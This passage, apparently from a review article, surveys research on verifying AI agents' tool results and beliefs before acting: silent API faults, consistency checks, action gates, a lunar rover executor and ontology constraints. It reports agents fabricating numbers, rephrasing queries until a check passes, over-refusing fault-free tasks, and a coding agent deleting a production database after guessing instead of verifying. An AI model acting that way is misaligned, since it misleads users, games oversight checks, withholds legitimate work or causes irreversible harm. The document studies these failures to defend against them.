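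Kaynar and colleagues varied only the content of the faulty result, at the same point in the same tasks, and confirmed that it affects how often agents fabricate. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, in 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and in 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable.

An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not reduce it on partial data, because the agent had no sign that rows were missing. The researchers then added a monitor that combines a stronger language model with ordinary code, which checks whether the numbers in an answer appear in some tool result and recalculates sums and averages. With the monitor, fabrication fell to 10.8% overall, but only to 32.1% on partial data. The sum of 32,000 is consistent with every row the agent received,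 so recalculating it from those rows does not reveal the error. A separate request for the number of rows could have shown that half were missing, if the tool counted them all.

### Conditions on a single result

The simplest check on a tool is a *postcondition*, a statement that must be true of its result. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, attach a contract to each tool, following a method that computer scientists use to prove programs correct. The contract contains a precondition for calling the tool and a postcondition *Q*. The system keeps a record *S* of trusted facts, each with a name, a value and a type. When a tool returns a result *r*, the record changes only if the postcondition holds:

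new *S* = update(*S*, *r*) if *Q*(*S*, *r*) is true, and otherwise *S* stays as it was.

The system discards a result that fails a postcondition, so the agent cannot build on it later. Postconditions can cover structure, format and the range of values, which is enough to reject a result with a missing field or a negative price. For the gene count, a natural postcondition is that the result is a whole number of at least zero, and 37,885 satisfies it. A stricter one could require every returned record to belong to a human gene, but the agent asked only for a count and received no records.

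ToolGate improves agents' performance on ordinary tasks. With it, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed 45% of a set of software repository management tasks, compared with 39% with the best rival method. But Liu and colleagues did not plant silent faults, so these scores don't show how many such faults postconditions catch.

Dip and colleagues tested Outcome Monitors, a method by Panthi and Abdelfattah that learns postconditions from normal responses, such as which fields are present and which values are always positive. On counting tasks, the learned conditions raised an alarm in 3.5% of runs with a silent fault and 6.2% of runs without one, so an alarm was not evidence of a fault.

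### Relations between several calls

A wrong count can look normal on its own but contradict the answers to related requests. Software testers use the term *metamorphic relation* for a rule about how the results of several requests must relate to one another, which can be checked without knowing the correct result of any of them. Similarly, a tank's water balance can expose a wrong level reading without a second level sensor.

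Dip and colleagues use such relations in a system called SilentGuard. It is part of the agent's *harness*, the program that carries out the language model's tool calls and hands back the results. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many samples passed quality control and came from tumours. Every sample that passed either came from a tumour or did not, so

*N*(passed and tumour) + *N*(passed and not tumour) = *N*(passed).

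If 250 samples passed and 90 of them came from tumours, a working API returns 90, 160 and 250, and the equation holds because 90 + 160 = 250. If the API ignores the tumour condition, it returns 250 every time, and the check fails because 250 + 250 does not equal 250.

The harness sends the two extra requests itself. Because the API might ignore any condition in the agent's query, the harness repeats the test for each one. A query with three conditions therefore needs up to six extra requests.

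The domain knowledge in this check is the meaning of "and" and "not", which is the same for genes, tissue samples and customer orders, so nobody has to write a new rule for each database or know roughly how large the count should be. But the rule assumes that every record clearly meets or fails each condition. If ten samples have no recorded type, a database may leave them out of both groups and correctly return 90 and 150, which add up to 240 instead of 250 and trigger a false alarm. New records arriving between the requests can also cause a false alarm. The relation held in all 25 queries that the researchers ran on live services, which is encouraging, but 25 is a small sample.

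Many APIs cannot run this test, so SilentGuard has several others.

| Check | What the harness does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count relation | Tests whether the parts add up to the whole | A fault that affects all the related requests consistently |
| Value swap | Changes a filter's value and tests whether the count changes | An ignored filter, if the total changes between the two requests |
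| Parameter list | Compares the names in the request with the API's published list | A typo in the value of a valid filter |
| Record check | Tests whether every returned record meets the filter and none appears twice | Records that the API left out |
| Learned conditions | Compares the result with patterns in normal responses | A plausible wrong number |

The value swap would expose the faulty gene count. If the harness replaces "human" with "mouse" and again gets 37,885, the filter had no effect. In the tests of public APIs, the value swap caught 26 of 28 ignored filter names. Either the count relation or the value swap caught each of the 15 typos in filter values, and neither raised a false alarm when the harness repeated the tests with correct spelling.

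When a result fails a check, the harness sends the request once more in case the fault was temporary. If the new result also fails, the response depends on the kind of check. The harness withholds the value if the check follows from logic or from the API's own documentation. If the check was learned from examples, it can easily be wrong, so its false-alarm rate is estimated as

1 / (*n* + 2),

where *n* is the number of normal results on which the check held. The harness withholds the value only if this estimate is at most 1%, which takes at least 98 examples. None of the learned checks in the experiments had more than 52, so they only ever produced warnings.

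### Warning the agent or withholding the value

Agents that find a fault can differ in what they do about it. To study this, Dip and colleagues gave seven openly available models 36 counting tasks on a catalogue of 400 invented records. They built six kinds of silent fault into the catalogue, and each fault recurred whenever the agent retried. The columns for wrong answers, right answers and abstentions refer to runs with a fault.

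| What the harness does after a failed check | Wrong answer | Right answer | Agent abstains | Right answer when there is no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warns the agent, whose instructions allow it to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the value | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone made almost no difference, although agents did notice it. In a test with an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and they mentioned the warning in 40% of their wrong answers. They still gave the number, much as the Qwen models had given arithmetic results they doubted.

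One explanation is that the models assumed they had to answer with a number. Telling them they could say "cannot be determined" reduced the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2% on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. A similar instruction without the check had no effect, and 73.3% of answers were wrong.

Withholding the value kept wrong answers below 4% for every model. The harness deletes the number from the response and gives the agent the reason. It also rejects a final answer unless the number comes from a query that passed the check and had at least as many conditions as any other query in the run. Without this rule, an agent could drop the condition about tumours and report the count of all samples, which would be correct for that query and pass the check. After two rejections, the harness returns the answer that the count cannot be determined.

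Deleting the number also matters. When the harness left it visible but still required a verified answer, 8.8% of answers were wrong. Agents often rephrased the query until some version passed, then reported that version's count.

A further experiment separated the effect of having evidence of a fault from the effect of having the power to act on it. A language model judged each tool result, in some runs with the results of the extra requests and in others without them. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or a decision that the harness enforced.

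| Share of wrong answers | Judge advises the agent | Harness enforces the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge does not see the extra requests | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge sees the extra requests | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Only the combination worked. A judge without the extra results could not distinguish wrong counts from right ones. When the judge had those results, the agents still reported 77.4% of the counts it flagged.

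More capable models had the same problem. Without a check, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gave wrong answers in 59% to 89% of runs with a fault. Sol, the version that did best on fault-free tasks, had the highest rate. Withholding reduced these rates to between 0% and 1.4%. When the researchers asked the models to run the count check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but right answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused to answer most of the time.

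### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers by abstaining, but it does not recover the right ones. It also suppresses some correct counts, because a fault can affect the extra requests without affecting the original one. For example, an API that ignores the word "not" returns the right number of tumour samples, but the relation fails.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs *λ* points. In runs with a fault, having no check and withholding the value are equally good when

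16.4 − 74.0*λ* = 2.4 − 1.7*λ*,

which gives *λ* ≈ 0.19. Withholding is therefore better if a wrong answer costs more than about a fifth of what a right answer is worth. That is a low bar, and for a count in a medical study or a financial report, the cost would be far above it.

Dip and colleagues also estimated that if a quarter of runs had a fault, an agent without a check would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of its answers would be wrong. With SilentGuard, it would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of its answers would be wrong.

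A more ambitious harness could try to repair the count by calculating it another way. On the six faults the researchers designed it for, this repair method gave the right answer 57.3% of the time and a wrong one 3.0% of the time. They then wrote six new kinds of fault and tested the harness on them without a language model. Out of 216 tasks, the repair method gave 102 wrong answers and labelled 49 of them as verified. SilentGuard gave 53 wrong answers, all from faults that its check could not detect. For instance, a filter that matches related words as well as the requested one returns counts that are wrong but still add up. The repair method is better for known faults, but its mistakes are worse because users have good reason to trust a number labelled as verified.

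The results on real services were much better. The researchers gave the seven open models documentation for nine public APIs with one filter name wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised right answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. The agents did recover here, because the harness stopped the bad request before it ran and, on most of these services, its list of permitted names included the correct one.

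The comparison with the parameter list alone gave nearly the same result, with 21.0% wrong. The simplest check, which is strictly speaking a format check on the request, was therefore the most useful in this experiment. API designers could get the same effect by rejecting unknown filter names, as five of the 15 services already do.

The parameter list helps less where filters belong inside the search text, as at the NCBI, where agents still gave wrong answers 57% of the time. The list doesn't help when the filter name is right but the value is wrong. In a test with iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, the documentation gave the wrong date format, and agents with only the parameter list got every answer wrong. The full system, which includes the value swap, reduced wrong answers to 20%, but agents abstained in 77% of runs and found the right count in only 3%.

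The extra requests also take time. In the catalogue tasks, SilentGuard increased the time for runs with a fault from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds and almost tripled the amount of text the agents processed.

### When the evidence for the check is also wrong

SilentGuard sends its extra requests to the same API that may be faulty. Other agents check a result by running the calculation again or looking at the underlying rows, usually with the same tools. Tao and Yin (2026) examined when this kind of checking helps in *When Tools Silently Lie*. In one of their tasks, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The tool returns the correct amount, $450,000, but attributes it to Store A instead of Store B, so no limit on the amount would reveal the error.

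In ToxicBench, a set of tasks by Tao and Yin, the source tables stay correct, and a program alters only what the tool returns to the agent. If the program alters just one result, the agent can find the correct data by looking at the table again.

In that situation, trying again was very effective. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, solved 89% of 118 tasks on its first attempt and all of them on a second attempt made from scratch. When the second attempt received the first answer with instructions to verify it, the score was 90%, or 97% with an added checklist. The 90% is probably too low, because human graders accepted several verified answers that the automatic scorer had rejected. Still, the instructions to verify had no clear advantage over a plain second attempt. The success of that plain attempt depended on the tool returning correct data the second time.

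Tao and Yin then let the program also alter later results, with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check and still adopted the wrong answer. In 78 of these, every such check had returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check returned unaltered data, but the researchers could automatically confirm for only one run that this data contained the right answer. Most of these failures therefore provide little evidence about whether agents ignore correct data.

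A smaller experiment controlled the evidence directly, using 24 questions about three public datasets, with two runs per question. After receiving wrong data, agents either started again or reviewed their earlier work. With correct data in the second round, they answered correctly in 48 of 48 fresh attempts and 47 of 48 reviews. When the program altered every value that mattered, neither approach produced any right answers.

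None of the 133 tasks in the main set offered an independent source. Every check used the same tables and software, so repeating a check could reproduce the same error and add little. To check a store's revenue independently, an agent would need a record from another source, such as the store's bank deposits.

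## Checking an agent's beliefs before an irreversible action

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a software company. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, but that volume held the live data.

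gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) reproduces what the agent wrote afterwards, including "I guessed instead of verifying" and an admission that it had not read how Railway's volumes behave across environments. This is weak evidence of what the agent believed when it acted, because a language model can write a plausible account of its reasons whether or not they were its reasons. But the deletion was safe only if the volume held nothing the company needed, and by its own account the agent had not checked. An agent can get into this position without receiving a single wrong tool result, because the error lies in its state estimate.

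### Unsupported, stale and persistent beliefs

The PocketOS agent apparently had no evidence about the volume's contents. Often an agent has some evidence, but it is weaker than it looks. A common source of such evidence is the record of the agent's own past actions. For *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,074 runs in which an agent filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, and declared the task done. In 393 of them, the grid contained a wrong entry that a success message had confirmed, although the message showed only that the program had saved the entry.

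In another experiment, the researchers froze an agent just after it had changed a database. They then separately varied whether the change was still in the database and whether the record showed success or failure. When the change was missing, models that continued from this point completed 45% of tasks if the record showed a failure and 28% if it showed success.

A well-supported belief can also become outdated. In an example from *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), a user repeats an earlier request to send money. The agent finds its note from the first time, skips looking up the contact, and pays a stranger. If the agent had only been answering a question, the stale note would have led to an outdated answer, which somebody could correct.

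Outdated beliefs are hard to notice because new information rarely contradicts them outright. For example, an agent may have a Berlin address stored for a user who mentions unpacking boxes in Lisbon. The user has probably moved, but never says that the address is wrong. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on such conflicts and found that they often accept an outdated assumption contained in a user's question.

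One remedy is to track when a fact could have changed. In *WorldLines* (2026), a household robot marks a belief as fresh if it saw the fact directly and nothing relevant has happened since. If the robot saw a laptop on the sofa and a person later enters that room out of its view, fixed rules can downgrade the laptop's position to uncertain because the person could have moved it, even if there is no evidence that they did.

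The third kind of error is a belief that persists despite evidence against it, like that of the agent that saw a knife and then went to look for one. Wang and colleagues call this *belief inertia*. To correct it, they have the agent write down its belief. The agent then states what it expected its last action to achieve, compares this with the observation, and rewrites the belief. In the formulas, the model already has the new observation when it writes the expectation, so the expectation is not a true forecast, but writing it does force the model to spell out any mismatch.

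The method raised success rates by about 3 percentage points on average when the researchers changed only the prompt, and by about 10 when they also trained models to use it. It succeeded 49.8% of the time, compared with 46.3% for asking the agent to reflect several times, and produced less text. However, the same model writes the expectation, the comparison and the new belief, so nothing outside the model confirms the result.

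### Why the next action decides what to check

All of these beliefs can be consistent with domain knowledge. Some storage volumes contain nothing important, most people keep the same bank account for years, and a knife is often in another room. These beliefs would all pass a consistency test, so an agent has to test instead whether evidence supports them.

Applying that test to every belief would be impractical, since an agent that manages a household or a database relies on thousands of them, but the agent can limit it to beliefs that matter for its next action. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) calls a claim *action-critical* if changing it from true to false would change whether the agent should be allowed to act. For the payment, the recipient's current account number is action-critical, but their birthday is not.

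How much evidence an agent needs also depends on the action. A robot that reaches for a part that isn't there loses a few seconds, but if it destroys the only working part, it can't undo the mistake by checking again later.

### A repair on the Moon

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a system based on this difference between actions, called *asymmetric knowledge-level replanning*. A language model plans what a lunar rover should do, and a separate program, the executor, decides which of the proposed actions may run. The researchers tested the system in simulated missions.

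A power unit at an unstaffed outpost near the Moon's south pole has switched itself off. Resetting it does not help, because a module inside has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but it is unusable. The only working modules are in a neighbouring unit that is still under power, and pulling one out permanently damages its connector. The rover therefore needs approval from Earth to remove one. Approval takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon drop below the horizon.

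The executor keeps a list of facts and marks each one true, false or undecided. At the start, it marks as true or false only what engineers have surveyed, such as the positions of the units and the routes between them. After that, it changes a mark only when the rover senses the fact or when measurements taken after an action show what the action achieved. To confirm that the rover has picked something up, for instance, the executor checks the angle of the gripper's jaws, the height of the lift and movement in the camera image. If these are inconclusive, it marks the fact undecided, even if it had marked it true or false before.

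This list never includes the inventory or the planner's claims. The planner may use the inventory to make guesses, so it can send the rover to slot 0 because an entry lists a spare there, but the entry cannot establish that the spare exists.

Two rules then determine what may run:

- A reversible action may run unless one of its preconditions is marked false.
- An irreversible action may run only if all its preconditions are marked true.

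The rules differ only in how they treat undecided facts. An action counts as irreversible if the rover cannot return to the earlier state using its reversible actions. This depends on the rover's abilities, since a human crew could replace a damaged connector.

In the repair, the rules work out as follows:

1. The planner assumes that a reset will fix the unit. A reset is reversible, so the executor allows it. The unit switches off again and the rover has lost a few seconds.
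2. The plan now requires a module from the powered unit. Removing it is irreversible, and Earth's approval is still undecided. The executor withholds the removal, and the rover sends the request.
3. While it waits, the rover takes the failed module out of the unit that has switched off. This is reversible because that unit has no power.
4. Earth approves. The executor marks the approval true, and the rover removes the working module.
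5. The rover installs the module and resets the unit. Measurements show that power is back, and only then does the executor report success.

When an irreversible action depends on several undecided facts, the executor calculates which set of measurements would settle all of them before their deadlines using the fewest resources. A request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds, so if Earth sets 925 seconds into the mission, the rover must send it within the first 616.5 seconds. In one run, the planner proposed the request at 723.5 seconds, and the executor stopped the mission at once because the answer could no longer arrive before Earth set.

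If a reversible action based on a guess fails, the rover must measure the guessed fact before relying on it again. Otherwise, it could keep returning to an empty slot because the inventory lists a part there.

### The safety theorem

Huang and colleagues prove that the rover never carries out an irreversible action while one of its preconditions is false. This holds for any planner, however bad, and any inventory, even one in which every entry is wrong. The proof assumes that

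- the facts marked at the start are true,
- every conclusive measurement is correct,
- actions change only what their descriptions list, and
- anything that can change by itself appears in the equipment's telemetry, which the executor reads immediately before each action.

The list starts with no incorrect marks, and each update either records a correct measurement or marks the fact undecided, so the list never contains an incorrect mark. Any fact marked true is therefore true, and an irreversible action runs only when all its preconditions are marked true. Engineers have to verify only the sensors and the descriptions of the actions, not a neural network.

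The last assumption is that the agent's beliefs are not stale, meaning that no fact the proof relies on can change unobserved between the measurement and the action. The proof would fail without this assumption, which is why the executor reads the telemetry so late.

To test the system, the researchers replaced the simulated rover with a faster random model of the missions and ran 21,000 trials with correct observations. They made the planner faulty in some trials and the inventory wrong in others. None of the trials included a hazardous action, meaning an irreversible action whose precondition was false. The theorem guarantees this when its assumptions hold, so the result mainly shows that the program implements the rules correctly.

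A more informative comparison is with an optimistic rule, which allows any action, reversible or not, unless a precondition is known to be false. This rule led to a hazardous action in 7% of the same trials. The researchers replayed all 2,033 trials in which it did so, including some with faulty observations. In 1,405 of them, nobody had checked the false precondition. In 616, a measurement had been inconclusive, and in only 12, the error came from the inventory. Unsupported beliefs therefore led to far more hazardous actions than false records did.

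A language model also proposes irreversible actions with undecided preconditions in normal operation. In 58 runs with the full rover simulation, the planner, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, made 19 such proposals, and the researchers inserted four more. The executor withheld all 23. Under the optimistic rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. In six of those, it put cargo on an occupied stand, and the cargo ended up on the ground, where the rover could not pick it up.

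### When the measurements are wrong

Real sensors make mistakes, so Huang and colleagues also ran trials in which each observed value had a fixed chance of being false.

| Share of observed values that are wrong | Trials with a hazardous action |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 2% | 0 of 5,000 |
| 5% | 2 of 1,000 |
| 10% | 4 of 1,000 |

Most wrong observations do no harm, because an error matters only if it makes a false precondition of an irreversible action look true. On the simulated rover, 0.72% of observed values were wrong, well within the range of error rates at which no hazardous actions occurred. The rate varied by source. Reading the serial plate at a storage position gave a wrong value 0.57% of the time, and the camera check for whether the gripper holds something was wrong in 3 of 64 cases.

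The researchers also treated every error in these trials as independent, although one long shadow near the lunar pole could spoil several camera readings at once. They say they have not yet tested low-angle shadows or correlated visual errors.

Qu (2026), in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning*, gives a guarantee that allows for wrong measurements. The system is for household tasks and keeps two separate stores, one for facts it has observed and one for a model's predictions. Predictions can only rule out candidate plans. The agent commits to a plan only if observed facts, or what follows from them, establish all its preconditions. If ε(*p*) is the chance that the observed value of fact *p* is wrong, then

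P(the plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(*p*),

where the sum runs over every fact the agent has checked since the start. With three checked facts and an error rate of 0.72% for each, the plan is feasible with a probability of at least 97.8%. Errors in the predictions do not appear in the formula. The bound also holds when errors share a cause, because it simply adds up the individual risks, although ε(*p*) must then include the bad conditions. It is pessimistic in treating every wrong fact as fatal, which helps to explain why the lunar trials went so much better.

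### What sensing costs

The researchers compared three rules on nine missions, with 27 runs for each rule.

| | Optimistic | Asymmetric | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided facts block | Nothing | Irreversible actions | All actions |
| Successful runs | 24 of 27 | 25 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Median time relative to the fastest run | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| Median mission time | 801 s | 991 s | 1,098 s |
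| Median number of physical actions | 21 | 24 | 32 |
| Median sensing time | 11 s | 17 s | 23 s |

The relative time compares each run with the fastest successful run on the same mission and counts a failure as infinitely slow, so the optimistic rule can have the shortest median time without having the best relative time. All the times exclude the language model's calls, because the mission clock stopped during them. Those calls took a median of 744 seconds per run under the asymmetric rule, so a real mission could take much longer.

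The measurements themselves are quick. In 17 of 19 cases, the executor settled the preconditions of an irreversible action with a single plate reading of 5.7 seconds, and Huang and colleagues prove that no equally safe rule based on measured facts could have taken less time. Getting into position to measure can take far longer. The rover needs an empty gripper to read a plate. In one type of delivery, it had already picked up the cargo, so it had to put the cargo back, read the plate and pick the cargo up again, which took more than eight minutes.

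Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the chance *p* that the belief is wrong, the loss *L* if the agent acts on a wrong belief, and the cost *c* of checking. The agent should check if

*p* × *L* > *c*.

If a belief has a 10% chance of being wrong, a 5.7-second reading saves time on average when a mistake would waste more than 57 seconds. For an eight-minute detour, the threshold is 80 minutes. Many failed grasps waste less than 57 seconds, but cargo locked in the wrong place until a crew arrives wastes far more than 80 minutes.

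Requiring proof before every action can prevent the agent from obtaining proof. If the rover doesn't know what it is holding, it has to put the item down on a free stand and read its plate to find out. To learn whether a stand is free, it has to read the plate there, which requires an empty gripper. The conservative rule forbids putting the item on a stand that might be occupied, so the rover is stuck. In the random trials with correct observations, 328 runs under this rule reached the limit on planner calls, and in 319 of them the gripper's contents were undecided. No run under the asymmetric rule ended this way.

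### Gates that read the database

A software agent can often do the equivalent of reading a plate with a database query that takes a fraction of a second. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used such queries in simulated customer service for an airline. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, so they will cancel a booking even when the airline's policy forbids it. When GPT-4o mini, a small model, handled the tasks, 78% of its failures left the database in a wrong state without any error message.

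The researchers added four *gates*, short programs that run before the agent changes a record. Each gate reads the current data and either allows the change or rejects it with a reason. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same when they repeated the test with three times as many runs. With the stronger GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test.

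The gate should read the stored data directly. In one task, a user gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 for agents without it. The gate relied on the stored booking and ignored what the user had told the agent.

The gates varied greatly in accuracy. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a change, while the baggage gate was right only 2 times out of 42. Even a correct block does not guarantee a good outcome. In one task, the gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and the agent never found a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts. Gates also add little where tools already enforce their own rules, as in the tests with an online shop.

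A gate that applies the right rule can still fail if its information is wrong. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested a banking agent that must verify a customer's identity before changing any record. Without a gate, the agent broke this rule in 4.3% of tasks. The researchers first divided the work into phases, such as verification and execution, and added a gate that sent the agent back if it reached execution without verifying the customer. The agent still broke the rule in 4.4% of tasks, because the gate sometimes misjudged which phase the agent was in.

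They then attached the same rule directly to the tools that change records. None of the agent's 467 changes went through before a successful verification. The agent completed 49% of tasks correctly, about the same as the 46% without a gate and well above the 20% for the version with phases. Each task cost about two and a half times as much as without a gate.

Lim and colleagues report results for this second gate only for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which rarely broke the rule anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 41.7% of tasks. A gate on the tools would have stopped those changes too, but we don't know how many tasks Haiku would then have completed.

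### Agents that must attach evidence

An agent that works in a web browser can't check a database to find out whether a button is the right one or an invoice is genuine. It has to judge from the page, which an attacker may have designed to mislead it. Zhang and colleagues require a separate piece of evidence for each such claim.

Before the agent clicks on an element, there must be evidence that the element exists at that position, matches the task, and comes from a safe source. Simple programs look for this evidence in the page's code, the text visible in the screenshot, and the description that browsers provide for screen readers. Each program issues a *certificate* that records what it found, where and when it found it, a confidence level, and whether the source is trustworthy. A gate allows the click if the certificates cover all three claims. If evidence is incomplete but the action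 is reversible, the gate asks for confirmation. If evidence contradicts the action or a required source is missing, the gate blocks the click.

The language model cannot issue certificates. When it was allowed to certify its own claims in a replay of recorded tasks, every unsafe action went through, the same result as with no gate. Using a second model as a judge was little better. GPT-5.4 allowed 99% of the unsafe actions in a set of 500 tasks, and the best of four improved versions allowed 79%.

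The full system was tested on 200 constructed tasks, of which 140 were attacks and 60 were legitimate. None of the attacks led to an unsafe action, and the agent completed every legitimate task. In a smaller trial with a real browser, the agent again took no unsafe action but completed only 85.7% of the legitimate tasks. The result depends on having several sources of evidence, since 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief succeeded when the gate consulted only one. The evidence is also still open to attack. In a separate stress test, 428 of 600 attacks on the page's metadata got past the programs that read it.

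A vision-language model can be a more useful judge when nobody is trying to deceive it. Before each step that changes something, the system in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives such a model the current screen and prompts it to judge whether the step should run now. The system blocks the step if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold, which alone sets the balance between missed errors and false alarms.

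### Facts and permissions

These systems mix the question of whether the agent's beliefs about the world are true with the question of whether somebody allows the action. An in-car assistant in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) handles the two separately. One gate checks whether the agent has ever made the observation that a rule depends on, and if not, requires the agent to make it. A different rule requires the driver's "yes" before the assistant opens a window more than 25% with the air conditioning on.

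| Check | Kind | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The stand for the cargo is empty | Fact | A plate reading |
| Earth has approved the removal | Permission | A reply from Earth |
| The airline's policy allows the cancellation | Permission that depends on facts | The stored booking |
| The agent has read the record it wants to change | Support | The log of tool calls |
| The bank's customer has passed the identity check | Procedure | The log of tool calls |
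| The driver agrees to open the window | Permission | The driver's answer |
| The button is where the agent wants to click | Fact | The page's code and the screenshot |

Huang and colleagues use one mechanism for both kinds of check: they treat Earth's approval as a fact that only a reply can establish. This is convenient, but a system can pass every check of one kind and fail the other. The banking agent never changed a record without verifying the customer, but it got about half of its tasks wrong, often because it entered the wrong details. An agent could also verify that a volume contains the production database and still have no permission to delete it.

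Checks based on a log also can't confirm that what the agent saw is still true, because they only show that it looked. The airline's cancellation gate avoids this problem by reading the data again just before the change.

The systems also handle undecided cases differently. Huang and colleagues' executor withholds an irreversible action until it has proof. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a verifier that finds the evidence ambiguous may let the action through or only issue a warning. The airline gates allow a change if the gate crashes, and a defective check in the car cannot block anything. These permissive defaults prevent needless refusals, which is reasonable for a seat heater, but a crashed gate should count as a refusal when the action is deleting a database.

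### Preconditions that nobody wrote down

A gate checks only the preconditions on its list. *VReAct* (2026) notes that a gate passes anything that is "wrong in a way its predicate does not express". For example, if no rule checks that the booking belongs to the customer, the airline's cancellation gate will approve an otherwise permitted cancellation of someone else's booking.

Zhang and colleagues include this in their own safety bound. The probability that an unsupported claim gets a forbidden action approved is at most

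δ(list) + δ(program) + Σ ε(*p*),

where δ(list) is the chance that the list omits a precondition that matters, δ(program) is the chance of a bug that bypasses the gate, and the sum covers false certificates for unsupported claims. Better sensors reduce only the last term. The first can be large. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to list the preconditions for 12 new tools, it found only 46% of the 50 that experts had defined, or 88% under a looser way of matching. Who should write these lists, and from what, is a separate problem.

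Refusing by default is one way to rely less on the list. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), every irreversible call goes to a human unless somebody has verified the agent's instructions for that kind of call. With this rule, people don't have to foresee every way a deletion could go wrong, but they still have to decide which actions are irreversible, and they can get that wrong too.

Huang and colleagues classed a lunar rover's picking up and putting down of parts as reversible, since the rover can normally undo both. It dropped the part in ten of 196 such actions. In five of the 58 runs under the asymmetric rule, an item ended up where the rover could not retrieve it, and the mission failed. None of these drops counted as a hazardous action, because the gate required proof only for removing modules from powered units and for handing over cargo.

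## Where the rules come from and when they reject the truth

A check lets a false belief pass if nobody has written down the rule that would catch it, and it rejects correct observations if its rule is wrong or outdated. How likely each problem is depends on where the rules come from.

| Source of the rule | What it covers | How it goes wrong | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Situations they thought of | They forget a case or simplify too much | Anyone who reads code |
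| Formal vocabulary with constraints | Everything that belongs to its classes | Software puts an object in the wrong class or place | Experts in the field, with some training |
| Records of normal operation | Patterns in those records | A habit passes for a law, or conditions drift | Engineers if the rule is a formula, hardly anyone if it is a neural network |
| Demonstrations and language models | Procedures that experts showed, and common facts | Valid methods that no expert showed get blocked | Anyone who reads the rules |
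| The agent itself | Whatever the agent thought to check | The checks test the wrong things | Anyone who reads the agent's program |

### Rules that people write

In *SAGE*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for a simulated household robot in about 250 lines of Python. Their program tracks where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. The robot must have found an object and have an empty hand before picking the object up, and it must have opened a container before putting anything inside. If a plan breaks a rule, the program stops the plan and gives the specific reason, and a language model rewrites the part that broke the rule.

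Across four language models and 38 tasks, the rules blocked 206 actions. For the simplest planner, the share of steps the simulator accepted rose by about 11 percentage points. This is good evidence because the rules have no access to the simulator's results. More structured planners gained less, and their gains were not statistically significant. The check takes 0.008 milliseconds per plan.

The rules do not test whether the robot's target exists. On a harder set of tasks, 53% of the steps named an object that was not in view, about the same share as for a rival planner without the rules. The program also updates its record as if each action had its usual effect. If the fridge door jams and nothing reports the failure, the program still records the fridge as open.

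#### A vocabulary and its constraints

An *ontology* is a formal vocabulary that defines a field's classes, such as robot or caution zone, and relations, such as "inside" or "near". A program can use this vocabulary to record what it detects as short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. *SHACL*, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a standard language for conditions that such statements must meet. A group of these conditions is called a *shape*.

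De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman, in *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, use 31 classes and 14 shapes to check scenes from a robot's camera. Suppose the software derives these statements from one image and the robot's own speed reading:

- robot 1 is a robot
- zone 3 is a caution zone
- robot 1 is inside zone 3
- robot 1 has a speed of 1.28 metres per second

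One rule limits the speed in a caution zone to 0.5 metres per second, so the check fails. The system reports which rule failed, which statements caused the failure, and what change would satisfy the rule. If an engineer later adds forklifts to the ontology as a kind of robot, a shape written for robots applies to them too.

The failure could mean either that the robot is driving too fast or that the camera has misplaced the edge of the zone. By contrast, a shape that forbids a pedestrian from being inside a wall could fail only if the picture was wrong. If a robot's speed is missing, the comparison has no value to test and reports no violation, unless another condition requires every robot to have a speed. PostgreSQL treats a missing price in much the same way.

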